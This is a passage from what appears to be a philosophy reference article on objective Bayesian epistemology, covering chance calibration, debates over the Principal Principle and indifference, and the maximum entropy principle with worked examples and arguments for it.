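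Another attraction of Chance Calibration is that it seems not to need the notion of admissibility, since nobody can now have evidence that is a better guide to an outcome than its present chance. But people can suppose things about the future, so Wallmann and Williamson add the condition that the rest of the evidence is admissible.

Gallow (2020) shows in *The Principle of Indifference and the Principal Principle are Incompatible* that doing without beliefs about chances creates a problem. Suppose someone thinks that every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then learns that the chance is at least 0.5. The chance she expects rises from 0.5 to 0.75. But her old degree of belief in heads, 0.5, is still within the permitted interval, so on Williamson's theory she should keep it. *Equivocation for the Objective Bayesian* (2015) suggests that objective Bayesians should spread belief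 evenly over hypotheses about the chance, which would give 0.75 here. Williamson could answer that nothing in the evidence favours an even spread over chances. Even so, it is hard to accept that she has no reason to lean towards heads after ruling out every chance that favours tails.

### A person who belongs to two classes

People usually know frequencies and have to estimate an individual's chance from them. Suppose Maria smokes and runs marathons. Of smokers her age, 20% develop heart disease within ten years, compared with 5% of marathon runners, but nobody has measured the rate among marathon runners who smoke. This is the reference class problem again, and Maria's doctor still needs some degree of belief that she will develop heart disease.

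If both frequencies count as reports about Maria's chance, her case is like that of the penny. The doctor's degree of belief should lie between 0.05 and 0.2 and, by equivocation, should be 0.2, the value closest to a half. An advantage is that the doctor need not decide which class is right.

But Maria's chance may lie outside the interval. If few people both smoke and run marathons, the rate of heart disease among them could be 40% or 1% without much effect on either of the known figures. A count of this narrower group would be a better guide, because it reflects more of the circumstances on which her chance depends, but a count of eight people would be of little use. The answer also depends on which frequencies the doctor treats as reports. If 30% of people with Maria's surname developed heart disease and the doctor treated this as a report too, the doctor's degree of belief would rise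 to 0.3. The doctor has to dismiss the surname as irrelevant before applying the norm, because the norm doesn't determine which frequencies are relevant.

### Events that have already happened

Once a coin has landed, its chance of having landed heads is 0 or 1, even if nobody has looked. The convex hull of these two values is the whole interval from 0 to 1, so Chance Calibration permits any degree of belief. The same is true of whether a patient already has a disease or whether a defendant committed a crime. In Bernoulli's ship example, the news reaches him after the loss, so each ship's chance of being the lost one is already 0 or 1, and the degree of belief of 1/2 that he took from the records needs some other basis.

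Williamson's solution is a separate rule of deference. Someone who knows the frequency of similar outcomes, or how strongly an expert believes the proposition, should adopt that number unless the rest of her evidence overrides it. For future events, he thinks we defer to frequencies and experts because they indicate chances, so a known chance takes priority. If a forecaster is 0.5 sure of rain but we know that the chance is 0.7, we should be 0.7 sure of rain. This explanation does not work for the past, because a doctor who is 0.53 sure that a patient has a disease cannot be estimating the present chance, which must be 0 or 1.

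One could instead take such numbers to indicate the chance just before the event. That is plausible for a coin toss but harder to apply to a disease that developed over several years, because the chance kept changing and no particular moment seems to be the right one. Williamson calls Chance Calibration the most fundamental rule for fitting belief to evidence, but in many everyday cases we fit belief to evidence using only the rule of deference.

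### Evidence that leaves out the mixtures

Wheeler (2012), in *Objective Bayesian calibration and the problem of non-convex evidence*, objects that qualitative evidence can restrict the chances to a set that is not convex, meaning that some mixtures of its members lie outside it. An example is evidence that two events are independent, which means that the chance of both is the product of their separate chances. Suppose an engineer knows that two machines of the same design fail independently of each other. Each has a 0.1 chance of failing today if the design is sound and a 0.9 chance if it is faulty, and she does not know which it is.

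| Probability function | One given machine fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances if the design is sound | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chances if the design is faulty | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Even mixture of the two | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The even mixture is in the convex hull, so the engineer may adopt it as her belief function. But the failures are dependent under this mixture, although she knows that they are independent.

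Williamson replied to Wheeler the same year in a note, "Calibration and Convexity". In his formulation of the norm, evidence confines the chance function to the set but belief only to the hull, so a belief function outside the set need not contradict the evidence. The example of the two machines supports him. If one machine fails, the engineer should become more confident that the other will fail too, since a failure suggests a faulty design. On the mixture, her degree of belief rises from 0.5 to 0.82, whereas it would stay at 0.5 if she treated the failures as independent. Likewise, de Finetti's coin tosses are independent given the coin's bias but not for someone who does not know the bias.

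This defence is less convincing if independence is all the engineer knows. There are four possible outcomes (both machines fail, neither fails, only the first fails, or only the second fails), and a chance function that makes any one of them certain also makes the failures independent. Every probability function over the outcomes is a mixture of these four functions, so Chance Calibration excludes none. Equivocation would give each outcome probability 1/4, which happens to make the failures independent, but it would give the same probabilities if she had no evidence at all.

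### Whether respect for chances implies indifference

An empirically based subjectivist accepts calibration and rejects equivocation. *The Principal Principle Implies the Principle of Indifference* (Hawthorne, Landes and colleagues, 2015), which Williamson co-wrote, argues that this combination is unstable. In the paper's example, someone knows only that the first of two tests has a 0.8 chance of being positive. Let A be the proposition that the first test is positive and F that the second is.

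1. By the Principal Principle, she should believe A to degree 0.8.
2. If she also learns F, she should still believe A to degree 0.8, because nothing she knows connects the tests.
3. If she learns instead only that the two tests have the same result, she should again believe A to degree 0.8, because she has no information about F.
4. These requirements are consistent only if her degree of belief in F was 0.5 to begin with.

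To check the last step, let f be her initial degree of belief in F. By step 2, her probability that both tests are positive is 0.8f, and her probability that both are negative is 0.2(1 − f). On learning that the results match, her degree of belief in A becomes

0.8f / (0.8f + 0.2(1 − f)).

This equals 0.8 only if f is 0.5. Any other chance strictly between 0 and 1 leads to the same result. The argument covers only contingent, logically simple propositions, so it does not require a degree of belief of 0.5 that a particular ticket won a lottery. If the argument succeeds, anyone who accepts the Principal Principle must also accept a principle of indifference for such propositions.

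Critics mostly reject step 3. If the person was 0.9 sure of F, a match is much more likely to mean two positives than two negatives, so her degree of belief in A should rise to 0.97. If she was 0.2 sure of F, it should fall to 0.5. Hawthorne and colleagues answer that such leanings are arbitrary without evidence about F and should not affect what counts as admissible. But subjectivists and objective Bayesians disagree precisely about whether people may have such leanings.

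Pettigrew (2017), in *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference*, proposes that information is admissible for A only if A is independent of it under every possible chance function. A match between the tests fails this condition. In his counterexample to the conclusion, someone with no evidence considers whether a sample of uranium will decay in the next hour. For her, the chance of decay could be anything from 0 to 1. If she leans towards the high chances, she may believe to degree 0.9 that the sample will decay and still defer to each possible chance on the supposition that it is the true one.

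Landes and colleagues reply that this definition makes the Principal Principle almost empty. Suppose a windsurfer knows that a coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads tomorrow, and also knows the time of tomorrow's high tide. Under the definition, the tide time is inadmissible because some possible chance functions link tides with coin tosses, so with suitable prior beliefs she could reasonably be 0.99 sure of heads. They think ordinary standards of reasonableness require her to stay at 0.5, and that the same standards support step 3. For example, suppose a goat has a 0.7 chance of being born brown. A farmer who learns that it has an identical twin, and so will be brown if and only if the twin is, should still believe to degree 0.7 that it will be brown.

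The tide example is a difficulty for Pettigrew, but the goat example gives little support to step 3. Identical twins match whatever colour they are, so learning that the goats are twins does not favour brown. Two unrelated tests, by contrast, match only by coincidence, and the probability of a coincidence depends on how likely each result was.

Michael Titelbaum and Casey Hart make a similar point with a fair coin and a race between six horses. Someone who gives Speedy a 1/6 probability of winning learns that the coin landed heads if and only if Speedy won, and their probability for heads falls from 1/2 to 1/6. Landes and colleagues answer that step 3 does not apply, because knowing that only one of six horses can win is information about F. The race is therefore not a counterexample to the condition, but it still shows that learning that one event happened if and only if another did can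 override a known chance.

Gyenis and Wroński (2017), in *Is it the Principal Principle that implies the Principle of Indifference?*, point out that the argument barely uses chance. The result follows for any A whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1, provided that neither learning F nor learning of a match changes that probability. They suspect that the assumptions already included indifference. Landes and colleagues reply that the Principal Principle and the conditions on admissibility justify those assumptions. The suspicion still seems right, because the formula above shows that, given step 2, step 3 holds exactly when f is 0.5.

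Wroński and colleagues also reject the conclusion, and they find a more general problem with treating admissible information as information that leaves the probability of A unchanged. If a die has five equally likely results, the chance of a 4 or a 5 is 2/5. Ruling out any of the results would change this probability, because 4s and 5s can't make up exactly two fifths of a group of fewer than five. In such a small model nothing informative about the result is admissible, so they think philosophers should revise the notion of admissibility or drop it.

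Full indifference conflicts with Lewis's Principal Principle. In the simplest case in Gallow's *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* (2022), an agent considers only A and the proposition that the chance of A is 1/3. If the agent gives each of the four combinations of truth values a probability of 1/4, their probability for A, given that its chance is 1/3, is 1/2, but the principle requires 1/3. Gallow allows that one can avoid the conflict by dividing belief evenly only among descriptions of what happens, leaving out the chances, but he sees little reason for the restriction. Williamson instead avoids the conflict by holding that learning that the chance is 1/3 directly requires a degree of belief of 1/3, whatever the earlier conditional probability was.

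Wallmann and Williamson offer another argument against subjectivists that does not need step 3. In their example, the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7, and someone is 0.3 sure, on weaker evidence, that a patient's cancer will return. Conditional on either both or neither happening, her probability of rain is exactly 0.5, because the two numbers cancel out. Wallmann and Williamson think she should at least be allowed to stay above 0.5, since a known chance ought to count for more than a weakly supported opinion. They blame the assumption that belief given some evidence must equal a conditional probability, but subjectivists can accept the 0.5. The 2015 argument relies on the same assumption, so Williamson can use that argument against subjectivists who accept the assumption, but he needs a different one for his own equivocation norm.

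## The maximum entropy principle and how it is applied

To apply the equivocation norm, an agent needs a way to measure how committed a set of beliefs is. With two outcomes this is easy, because the less committed degree of belief is the one closer to a half. With three outcomes it is harder to tell, for example, whether probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 are more or less committed than 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15.

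Jaynes and Williamson measure this with entropy,

H(p) = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes and a term with p = 0 counts as 0. The logarithms here are natural ones, but another base would only change the unit. The quantity −log p is 0 for a certain outcome and grows as the outcome becomes less probable. Entropy is the average of this quantity, weighted by the probabilities.

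| A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By this measure, the assignment 0.5, 0.5 and 0 is the more committed of the two because it rules out C. Under the maximum entropy principle, an agent should adopt the probability function with the highest entropy among those that fit the evidence. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, favours this function because it "assumes the least" about what the agent does not know.

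### Why there is only one answer

The principle gives exactly one answer whenever the functions that fit the evidence form a closed convex set. A set is closed if it includes its boundary, so "below 0.3" does not define a closed set because it leaves out 0.3 itself. Since entropy varies smoothly, some function in a closed set must have the highest entropy.

Because the set is convex, two functions in it cannot tie for the highest entropy. The curve −x log x bends downwards everywhere (its second derivative is −1/x), so its height midway between two points is greater than the average of its heights at those points. Entropy is a sum of such terms, so an even mixture of two different probability functions has a higher entropy than the average of their entropies. If two functions in the set tied for the highest entropy, their even mixture would also belong to the set, by convexity, and would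 have a higher entropy than either, which is impossible.

For example, suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.3 or 0.7. Each value gives an entropy of 0.61, so without mixtures the principle would not determine which to adopt. But the calibration norm allows every degree of belief from 0.3 to 0.7, and the principle selects 0.5 because it has the highest entropy, 0.69.

### Indifference as a special case

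Williamson (2009), in *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, describes the same choice in another way. He defines an "equivocator", the function that gives each of n outcomes the probability 1/n, and asks the agent to get as close to it as the evidence permits. He measures the distance from p to another function q by cross-entropy,

d(p, q) = Σ p log(p/q).

If q is the equivocator, the cross-entropy distance from p to q equals log n − H(p). Since log n is the same for every p, the function closest to the equivocator is the one with the highest entropy. Cross-entropy is a distance only in a loose sense, because it depends on direction. The distance from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to an even split is 0.37, but the distance in the other direction is 0.51.

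Cross-entropy is never negative, and it is 0 only if p and q are the same. This follows from the fact that log x is never greater than x − 1 and equals it only when x is 1. Applying this to x = q/p for each outcome with p above 0 gives

−d(p, q) = Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ (q − p) ≤ 0.

So no function has an entropy above log n, and only the equivocator reaches it. An agent without any evidence about the outcomes should therefore give them equal probabilities. This is the Principle of Indifference, which depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities, so the maximum entropy principle does too.

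### Three outcomes and a lower limit

Suppose an experiment has the possible outcomes A, B and C, and the evidence requires only that P(B) be at least 3/4. Write b for P(B). Whatever b is, A and C share the remaining 1 − b, and entropy is highest if they share it equally. The entropy is then

H = −b log b − (1 − b) log((1 − b)/2),

and its slope as b changes is log((1 − b)/(2b)). The slope is 0 when b is 1/3, which is the even distribution, and negative for every larger b. Over the permitted range, from 3/4 to 1, entropy therefore falls all the way, and the agent should choose the lowest permitted value. The answer is

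P(A) = 1/8, P(B) = 3/4, P(C) = 1/8,

with an entropy of 0.74. Keeping b at 3/4 but giving A 0.05 and C 0.20 lowers the entropy to 0.69, and raising b to 0.8 lowers it to 0.64. The agent ends up with the same beliefs as someone whose evidence puts P(B) at exactly 3/4.

### Jaynes's die

Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* reproduces a harder problem that Jaynes set in lectures at Brandeis University in 1962. Someone has thrown a die many times, and we know only that the throws averaged 4.5 spots, where a fair die would average 3.5. The problem is to find the probability of each face on the next throw.

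Jaynes treats the average as a constraint on the expected value of the next throw. Let p_n be the probability of n spots. We want the highest entropy for which the p_n sum to 1 and the n·p_n sum to 4.5. Lagrange's method is to subtract each constraint from the entropy, multiplied by an unknown number:

L = −Σ p_n log p_n − λ(Σ n·p_n − 4.5) − μ(Σ p_n − 1).

At the maximum, a small change in any p_n makes no difference to L, so the derivative with respect to each p_n is 0:

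−log p_n − 1 − λn − μ = 0, and hence p_n = e^(−1 − μ) · e^(−λn).

The factor e^(−1 − μ) is the same for every face, and its only job is to make the probabilities sum to 1. Writing x for e^(−λ), we get

p_n = x^n / (x + x^2 + x^3 + x^4 + x^5 + x^6).

Each face is therefore x times as probable as the face with one spot fewer. To find x, we use the average. Setting the expected value to 4.5 and simplifying gives

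3x^5 + x^4 − x^3 − 3x^2 − 5x − 7 = 0.

This equation has only one positive solution, about 1.449.

| Spots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

Because entropy is concave, this solution is the maximum. Its entropy is 1.61, compared with 1.79 for a fair die. Many other probability functions also have an expected value of 4.5. One gives 1/4 each to 3, 4, 5 and 6, but its entropy is only 1.39, and it gives 1 and 2 zero probability although the evidence doesn't rule them out. Leclercq's *Maximum entropy principle* sets up the case of an average of 4 in the same way. Each face is then only about 1.19 times as probable as the one before it.

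The exponential form is general. If the evidence fixes the expected values of several quantities f_1, …, f_m, Jaynes gives the solution as

p(v) = exp(λ_1 f_1(v) + … + λ_m f_m(v)) / Z,

where v is a complete outcome and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. He uses it, for example, to estimate where an impurity atom sits in a crystal, given an average from X-ray experiments.

### What evidence can become a constraint

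The method works only on what Jaynes calls testable information. Information is testable if, for any proposed probability function, there is a procedure that settles whether the function agrees with it. "The quantity is below 6" is testable, and so is "there is at least a 90% probability that it is above 10". Jaynes's example of untestable information is that a certain Jones was very pleased to hear that the quantity might be above 100. If Jones is a good judge, his pleasure is relevant, but nobody can say which probability functions agree with it. Some information becomes testable once we know more. Laplace offered odds of 11,000 to 1 that his estimate of Saturn's mass was within one per cent of the truth, but we can use those odds only if we know how he calculated them.

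In the simplest cases, the calibration norm already supplies the constraints. Williamson adds that a proposition the agent takes for granted has a probability of 1, and that a frequency should come from the narrowest class for which there are figures. When constraints contradict one another, as the two frequencies did for Maria's doctor, he takes the largest consistent groups of constraints and then the convex hull of the probability functions that satisfy at least one group.

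The average in Jaynes's problem is harder to justify as a constraint, since it describes past throws and the constraint is about the next one. Porta Mana (2009), in *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle*, worked out fifteen dice problems to see when it is reasonable to use a past average as an expected value. If a die has been thrown once and landed on six, the average is 6, and the only probability function with that expected value makes another six certain. Even with an average of 5 over twelve throws, he finds that the principle assigns too much probability to five and six. With very many throws he finds the answers reasonable, though he grants that these judgments are partly a matter of taste.

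An objective Bayesian can reply that a single throw is very weak evidence about the die's chances. It supports at most a wide interval for the expected value, and if the interval includes 3.5, the principle gives each face a probability of 1/6. This reply seems right, but it fits badly with Williamson's view of confidence intervals. If the range from 0.7 to 0.8 for the chance of rain is a confidence interval, he thinks calibration arguably requires a degree of belief of 0.75, the most plausible value, which leaves no role for equivocation. Applied to a few throws of a die, the same reasoning would again set the expected value equal to the sample average.

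Porta Mana also compares the principle with conditionalising on the average of a very large number of throws. One exchangeable prior leads to exactly the same probabilities as the principle. Another, which also treats the six faces alike, leads to the probability function that maximises Σ log p. For an average of 4.5, this function gives a six a probability of about 0.39 instead of 0.35. A subjectivist may start from either prior, so the average alone does not commit them to Jaynes's numbers.

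Qualitative evidence causes a different problem. Williamson discusses Daniel Hunter's puzzle about three people invited to a party. Clyde will find out whether Albert and Bill are going before he decides, but they will know nothing about his plans. The probability that Clyde goes is 0.1 if both the others go, 0.5 if only one does and 0.8 if neither does. Without the information about Clyde, the principle makes Albert's and Bill's decisions independent, each with a probability of 0.5. If we add these three probabilities as constraints, the probability that Bill goes becomes 0.48, and it falls to 0.41 if we learn that Albert is going. That can't be right, because what Clyde will do later gives us no reason to connect their decisions.

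Williamson blames the way Hunter applied the principle. Hunter's constraints contain the numbers but leave out the knowledge that Clyde's decision is an effect of the other two. Williamson has a separate rule for turning such causal knowledge into constraints, but he admits that he has none for some other qualitative knowledge. After seeing a million black ravens, for instance, an agent should expect the next one to be black partly because it is also a raven, and it is unclear how to write that as a constraint.

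The method may not apply to relations between individuals. Grove, Halpern and Koller, in *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy*, treat all complete descriptions of a large population as equally likely and count those that fit the evidence. If 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis and Eric has jaundice, Eric has hepatitis in about 80% of these descriptions. They prove that such counting often agrees with maximum entropy when the evidence is only about properties of individuals, such as having jaundice. They suspect that entropy has no role once the evidence includes relations, such as who infected whom. Williamson (2024), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, holds that Jaynes's principle must be generalised to apply to first-order logic, which can express such relations.

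The maximum entropy principle also gives no answer when there are infinitely many exclusive possibilities, such as which positive whole number someone has in mind. Spreading belief evenly over the first n numbers gives an entropy of log n, which grows without limit as n increases, and no probability function spreads belief evenly over all of them. Williamson accepts that the choice of probability function is then partly subjective.

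### The cost of computing

Even when the constraints are clear, the calculation can be too long to carry out. With n yes-or-no variables there are 2^n complete outcomes. Because their probabilities sum to 1, there are 2^n − 1 unknowns, or 31 for five variables and about a billion for thirty. The computer scientist Judea Pearl criticised maximum entropy methods on this ground in 1988, and his criticism influenced researchers who wanted to build reasoning programs.

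Computer scientists were already looking for more efficient ways to maximise entropy. Goldman and Rivest showed how to replace the usual repeated approximation with a direct calculation, but their method requires collecting and tabulating additional data. Williamson's reply to Pearl, first published as *Maximising Entropy Efficiently* (2002), needs no additional data. It uses the constraints to identify, before maximising entropy, certain variables that will be independent.

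His example has five yes-or-no variables, A1 to A5, and four constraints. One constraint involves A1 and A2 (for instance, A2 has probability 0.9 given A1), another A2, A3 and A4, another A3 and A5, and another A4 alone.

To draw the constraint graph, he joins two variables with a line whenever they occur in the same constraint. The lines are A1–A2, A2–A3, A2–A4, A3–A4 and A3–A5. Every path from A1 to A3, A4 or A5 goes through A2. Williamson shows that, in the function of highest entropy, A1 must then be independent of those three variables given A2. The exponential form explains why. Each f in it involves only the variables of one constraint, so the probability of a complete outcome is a product of the form

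g_1(A1, A2) · g_2(A2, A3, A4) · g_3(A3, A5) · g_4(A4).

Once we fix the value of A2, A1 occurs only in the first factor and the other three variables only in the rest, so learning their values gives us no further information about A1.

Williamson next turns the lines into arrows, without creating any loops, to obtain a Bayesian network. The network consists of this graph and the probability of each variable given its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. The arrows here show only which probabilities depend on which and have no causal meaning. The probability of a complete outcome is the product of the five conditional probabilities.

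| Variable | Parents | Probabilities to specify |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | None | 1 |
| A2 | A1 | 2 |
| A3 | A2 | 2 |
| A4 | A2, A3 | 4 |
| A5 | A3 | 2 |
| Total | | 11 |

A4 needs four numbers because its two parents have four combinations of values. The network therefore needs 11 numbers, whereas a full list of outcomes has 32. The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. If each of twenty variables shared a constraint only with the next one in line, 39 numbers would replace about a million. Williamson expects large problems to be roughly like this because each hospital department, for example, collects statistics on only a few of the variables the hospital measures.

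The saving depends on each constraint involving only a few variables. A single constraint on all five variables would join every pair, and the network would need 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 numbers, no fewer than before.

Landes and Williamson (2022) tested a newer version of the method in *Objective Bayesian Nets for Integrating Consistent Datasets*, using artificial data split into three datasets that measured different but overlapping sets of variables. With twenty variables, maximising entropy required finding an average of about 28,000 unknowns when the process that generated the data had relatively few links between variables, and about 97,000 when it had more.

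Having fewer unknowns did not always make the network method faster. Of nine test problems with twelve variables, the network method was faster on four and direct maximisation on five. On one problem the network method took about 17 minutes and direct maximisation more than four hours, but on another the network method took nearly 22 hours and direct maximisation less than six minutes. Landes and Williamson think that rewriting the problem in terms of the network can make it non-convex. A search may then stop at a local maximum that is lower than the true maximum, and in a few tests direct maximisation found a function of higher entropy than the network method did. They recommend direct maximisation when it is computationally feasible and the network method otherwise.

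In the worst case, neither method is practical. If none of the datasets has variables of its own, the network can leave almost as many unknowns as the direct method. A theorem in Jeff Paris's work suggests that no better method will remove this difficulty. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can even approximate the function of highest entropy in polynomial time. Calculating probabilities from a Bayesian network, Pearl's preferred tool, is also intractable in the worst case, but people use these networks because typical cases are much easier.

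## Arguments for the least committed belief

An empirically based subjectivist can accept all the mathematics behind the maximum entropy principle and still believe to degree 0.25 that it will snow when the frequency of snow is between 0.2 and 0.3. Her belief fits the evidence, so objective Bayesians have to explain why 0.3 would be better. Jaynes would say she assumes something she does not know. Later defenders of the principle have argued that she departs from common sense, or that she risks larger losses than necessary.

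### Assuming nothing that one does not know

Jaynes's 1957 argument has two premises. The first is that people should not build information they lack into their beliefs. The second is that entropy measures how much a probability function leaves open. Anyone who adopts a function with less than the maximum entropy the evidence allows has therefore added information that the evidence does not supply.

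Jaynes relied on Shannon for the second premise. *Bayesianism and Information* (Wilde and Williamson 2015) explains that Shannon showed entropy to be the only measure of uncertainty that changes smoothly with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally probable outcomes, and adds up correctly when a problem has two stages. Suppose we toss a fair coin and toss it again only if it lands tails. The three possible results have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Each toss has an entropy of 0.69, but the second happens only half the time, so the total is 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.69, or 1.04. Applying the entropy formula directly to the three results gives the same total.

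The first premise is the weaker one. Someone who is 0.25 sure of snow need not claim to know anything that other people don't. She has an opinion, and subjectivists think that people may have opinions that the evidence does not require. Calling her opinion a bias assumes that the subjectivists are wrong. Williamson makes this criticism himself. Jaynes assumed that beliefs should be non-committal, and Shannon's theorem only supplied a way to measure how non-committal they are.

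Newer derivations often contain the same assumption. In *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning*, Toda (2011) tries to explain why we should maximise entropy. One of his axioms is that a reasoner should be "maximally conservative", changing earlier probabilities as little as new information allows. His reason is that someone willing to abandon those probabilities easily should not have adopted them in the first place. This reasoning is sensible for someone who already has a prior, but it doesn't explain why the prior should be uniform. For that, Toda adds Laplace's principle of indifference as a separate axiom.

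It is also debatable whether the function of highest entropy adds no information. Suppose someone has no evidence about a hundred unrelated yes-or-no questions. The principle makes her 0.5 sure that each answer is yes and treats the answers as independent. She is then 0.96 sure that between 40 and 60 of the answers are yes, which is a confident opinion to hold without evidence. Jaynes could reply that about 96% of all possible lists of answers have a total in this range, so she could be less sure only by favouring some lists over others. This is true, but it means that being uncommitted about the lists gives her a confident opinion about the total. The premise that she should not add information does not settle whether she should be uncommitted about the lists or about the total.

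Böttcher and Wheeler (2024), in *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks*, grant that Jaynes's ideas have been useful, for example in methods for training neural networks, but deny that maximum entropy is a fundamental principle of rational inference. They argue that deriving the usual exponential formulas requires the right constraints, and that whether the data supply them is a matter of luck. An objective Bayesian can answer that the principle selects a function from any closed convex set, whether or not that function has a simple formula, and that finding the constraints is a task for the calibration norm. However, that norm does not always settle the constraints, just as it does not always settle the choice of confidence interval.

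### Conditions on a rule of inference

Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská gave another argument in 1990. They defined an inference process as a rule that takes any consistent set of linear constraints and selects one probability function that satisfies them. They listed conditions that a sensible inference process should meet, and proved that only the maximum entropy principle meets them all.

| Condition | What it requires |
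|---|---|
| Equivalence | Two ways of stating the same constraints lead to the same beliefs |
| Renaming | If we swap the names of the outcomes, the probabilities swap in the same way |
| Irrelevant information | Constraints on unrelated matters make no difference |
| Obstinacy | Learning a constraint that one's beliefs already satisfy changes nothing |
| Relativisation | Beliefs about what happens if A is true do not depend on constraints about what happens if A is false |
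| Independence | Without evidence of a connection between two events, treat them as independent |
| Open-mindedness | Give probability 0 only to what the evidence rules out |
| Continuity | Small changes in the constraints lead to small changes in belief |

In the earlier case of three outcomes A, B and C, the evidence requires only that P(B) be at least 3/4. Swapping the names of A and C leaves this constraint unchanged, so the inference process must return the same function as before. But the renaming condition requires it to return that function with the probabilities of A and C swapped, so A and C must have the same probability. With no constraints, the same reasoning applies to every pair of outcomes and yields the Principle of Indifference.

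Suppose a doctor knows only that a patient has a 0.6 chance of a rash and a 0.8 chance of a fever. The chance of both could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The independence condition requires the doctor to believe to degree 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 that the patient will have both.

Some of these conditions are hard to object to, such as the requirement that rephrasing the same constraints should not change the conclusions. But Schramm and Greiner, in *Non-Monotonic Reasoning on Probability Models*, describe maximum entropy as an extension of two principles, indifference and independence, which a subjectivist is most likely to reject. Our doctor may suspect that the rash and the fever tend to go together and believe in their conjunction to degree 0.55. If she has seen this in similar diseases, she has evidence of a connection and the independence condition does not apply. If she only has a hunch, defenders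 of the condition will say that she is not entitled to favour a connection, which is Jaynes's first premise again.

A subjectivist can also deny that there has to be a single answer, as a permissivist does in rejecting Shore and Johnson's first axiom. Suppose a rule returned every function that fits the constraints. Swapping A and C would rearrange the functions in this set but leave the set unchanged, so the rule would respect renaming without requiring anyone to give A and C equal probabilities. Renaming therefore leads to indifference only for those who already accept that the evidence determines one answer.

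*Common sense and maximum entropy* (Paris 1998) reduces the list of principles to the single principle that essentially similar problems should have essentially similar solutions. This is more elegant, but subjectivists can reject it just as easily, because in their view two people with the same evidence and different opinions do not face essentially similar problems.

The conditions are more useful in disputes among objective Bayesians, who already want a single answer. *Invariant Equivocation* examines a rival rule that selects the centre of mass of the permitted functions, in effect their average when all count equally. In the snow example this rule gives 0.25 instead of 0.3. For the patient it gives 0.5, halfway between 0.4 and 0.6, and so violates the independence condition. The theorem therefore gives someone who is looking for a rule, such as the designer of an expert system, a much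 stronger reason to choose maximum entropy than it gives someone who isn't.

### The smallest worst case

The third argument is that a non-committal agent minimises her worst-case expected loss. Suppose that an agent who believes to degree q in the outcome that actually occurs suffers a loss of −log q. She loses nothing if she was certain of that outcome, 0.69 if she believed it to degree a half, and an infinite amount if she believed it to degree zero. Suppose also that she knows only that the chances lie in some closed convex set. The central result, which Flemming Topsøe published in 1979, is that the belief function with the smallest worst-case expected loss is then the member of that set with the highest entropy.

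In the snow example, let x be the agent's degree of belief in snow and p the chance of snow. Her expected loss is

−p log x − (1 − p) log(1 − x).

Since this changes at a constant rate as p changes, the worst case is always at one end of the interval.

| Degree of belief in snow | Expected loss if the chance is 0.2 | Expected loss if the chance is 0.3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.639 | 0.639 |
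| 0.25 | 0.507 | 0.617 | 0.617 |
| 0.30 | 0.526 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| 0.35 | 0.555 | 0.616 | 0.616 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

A degree of belief of 0.3 has the smallest worst case, 0.611. The agent could have chosen 0.35 or 0.5, which do not fit the evidence, but both have a larger worst case. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, stress that the best choice's fit with the evidence is a result and not an assumption, so the argument supports calibration as well as equivocation.

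They also give a short proof for cases where the evidence fixes an expected value, as in Jaynes's problem of the die whose throws average 4.5 spots. In his solution each face is 1.449 times as probable as the one before it, so the logarithmic loss of an agent who adopts it falls by log 1.449, or 0.37, with each extra spot. Her expected loss therefore depends only on the expected number of spots. Since that is 4.5 under every permitted chance function, her expected loss is always 1.61, the entropy of her belief function. If the true chances were Jaynes's probabilities, an agent with any other belief function would have an expected loss above 1.61, because the belief function that matches the chances has the lowest expected logarithmic loss. That agent's worst-case expected loss must therefore be above 1.61.

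The mathematics is undisputed, but the logarithmic measure of loss and the focus on the worst case still need justification.

Topsøe's own reason for using the logarithm came from communication. If we design an efficient code around our beliefs, an outcome we believe to degree q gets a code word of −log₂ q binary digits, so an outcome believed to degree 1/8 gets three. Logarithmic loss is then the length of the message. Few losses are message lengths, and other measures of loss lead to other beliefs. Grünwald and Dawid show how to define an entropy for each measure, so that maximising the entropy minimises the worst-case loss. Grünwald (2013), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, likewise notes that different prediction games have different best strategies. If we measure loss for Jaynes's die by adding up the squared errors over the six faces, the probabilities rise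 from face to face by equal steps instead of equal ratios, and a six gets 0.31 instead of 0.35.

Williamson's answer is that we usually form beliefs before we know what we will use them for, so we need a default measure of loss. Wilde and Williamson list four things that he thinks we may presume about it. Fully believing the truth costs nothing. The less one believes the truth, the greater the loss. The loss depends only on the degree of belief in the outcome that occurs, and not on how one divided the rest. Finally, the losses on two unrelated problems add up. The last presumption does most of the work. If an agent believes two unrelated truths to degrees x and y, she believes their conjunction to degree xy, so the loss f must satisfy

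f(xy) = f(x) + f(y).

Given the other presumptions, only a multiple of −log x, where x is the degree of belief in a truth, makes the losses on two independent truths add up to the loss on their conjunction. Under a simpler measure such as 1 − x, someone who believes each truth to degree 0.5 would lose 0.5 on each but only 0.75 on the conjunction.

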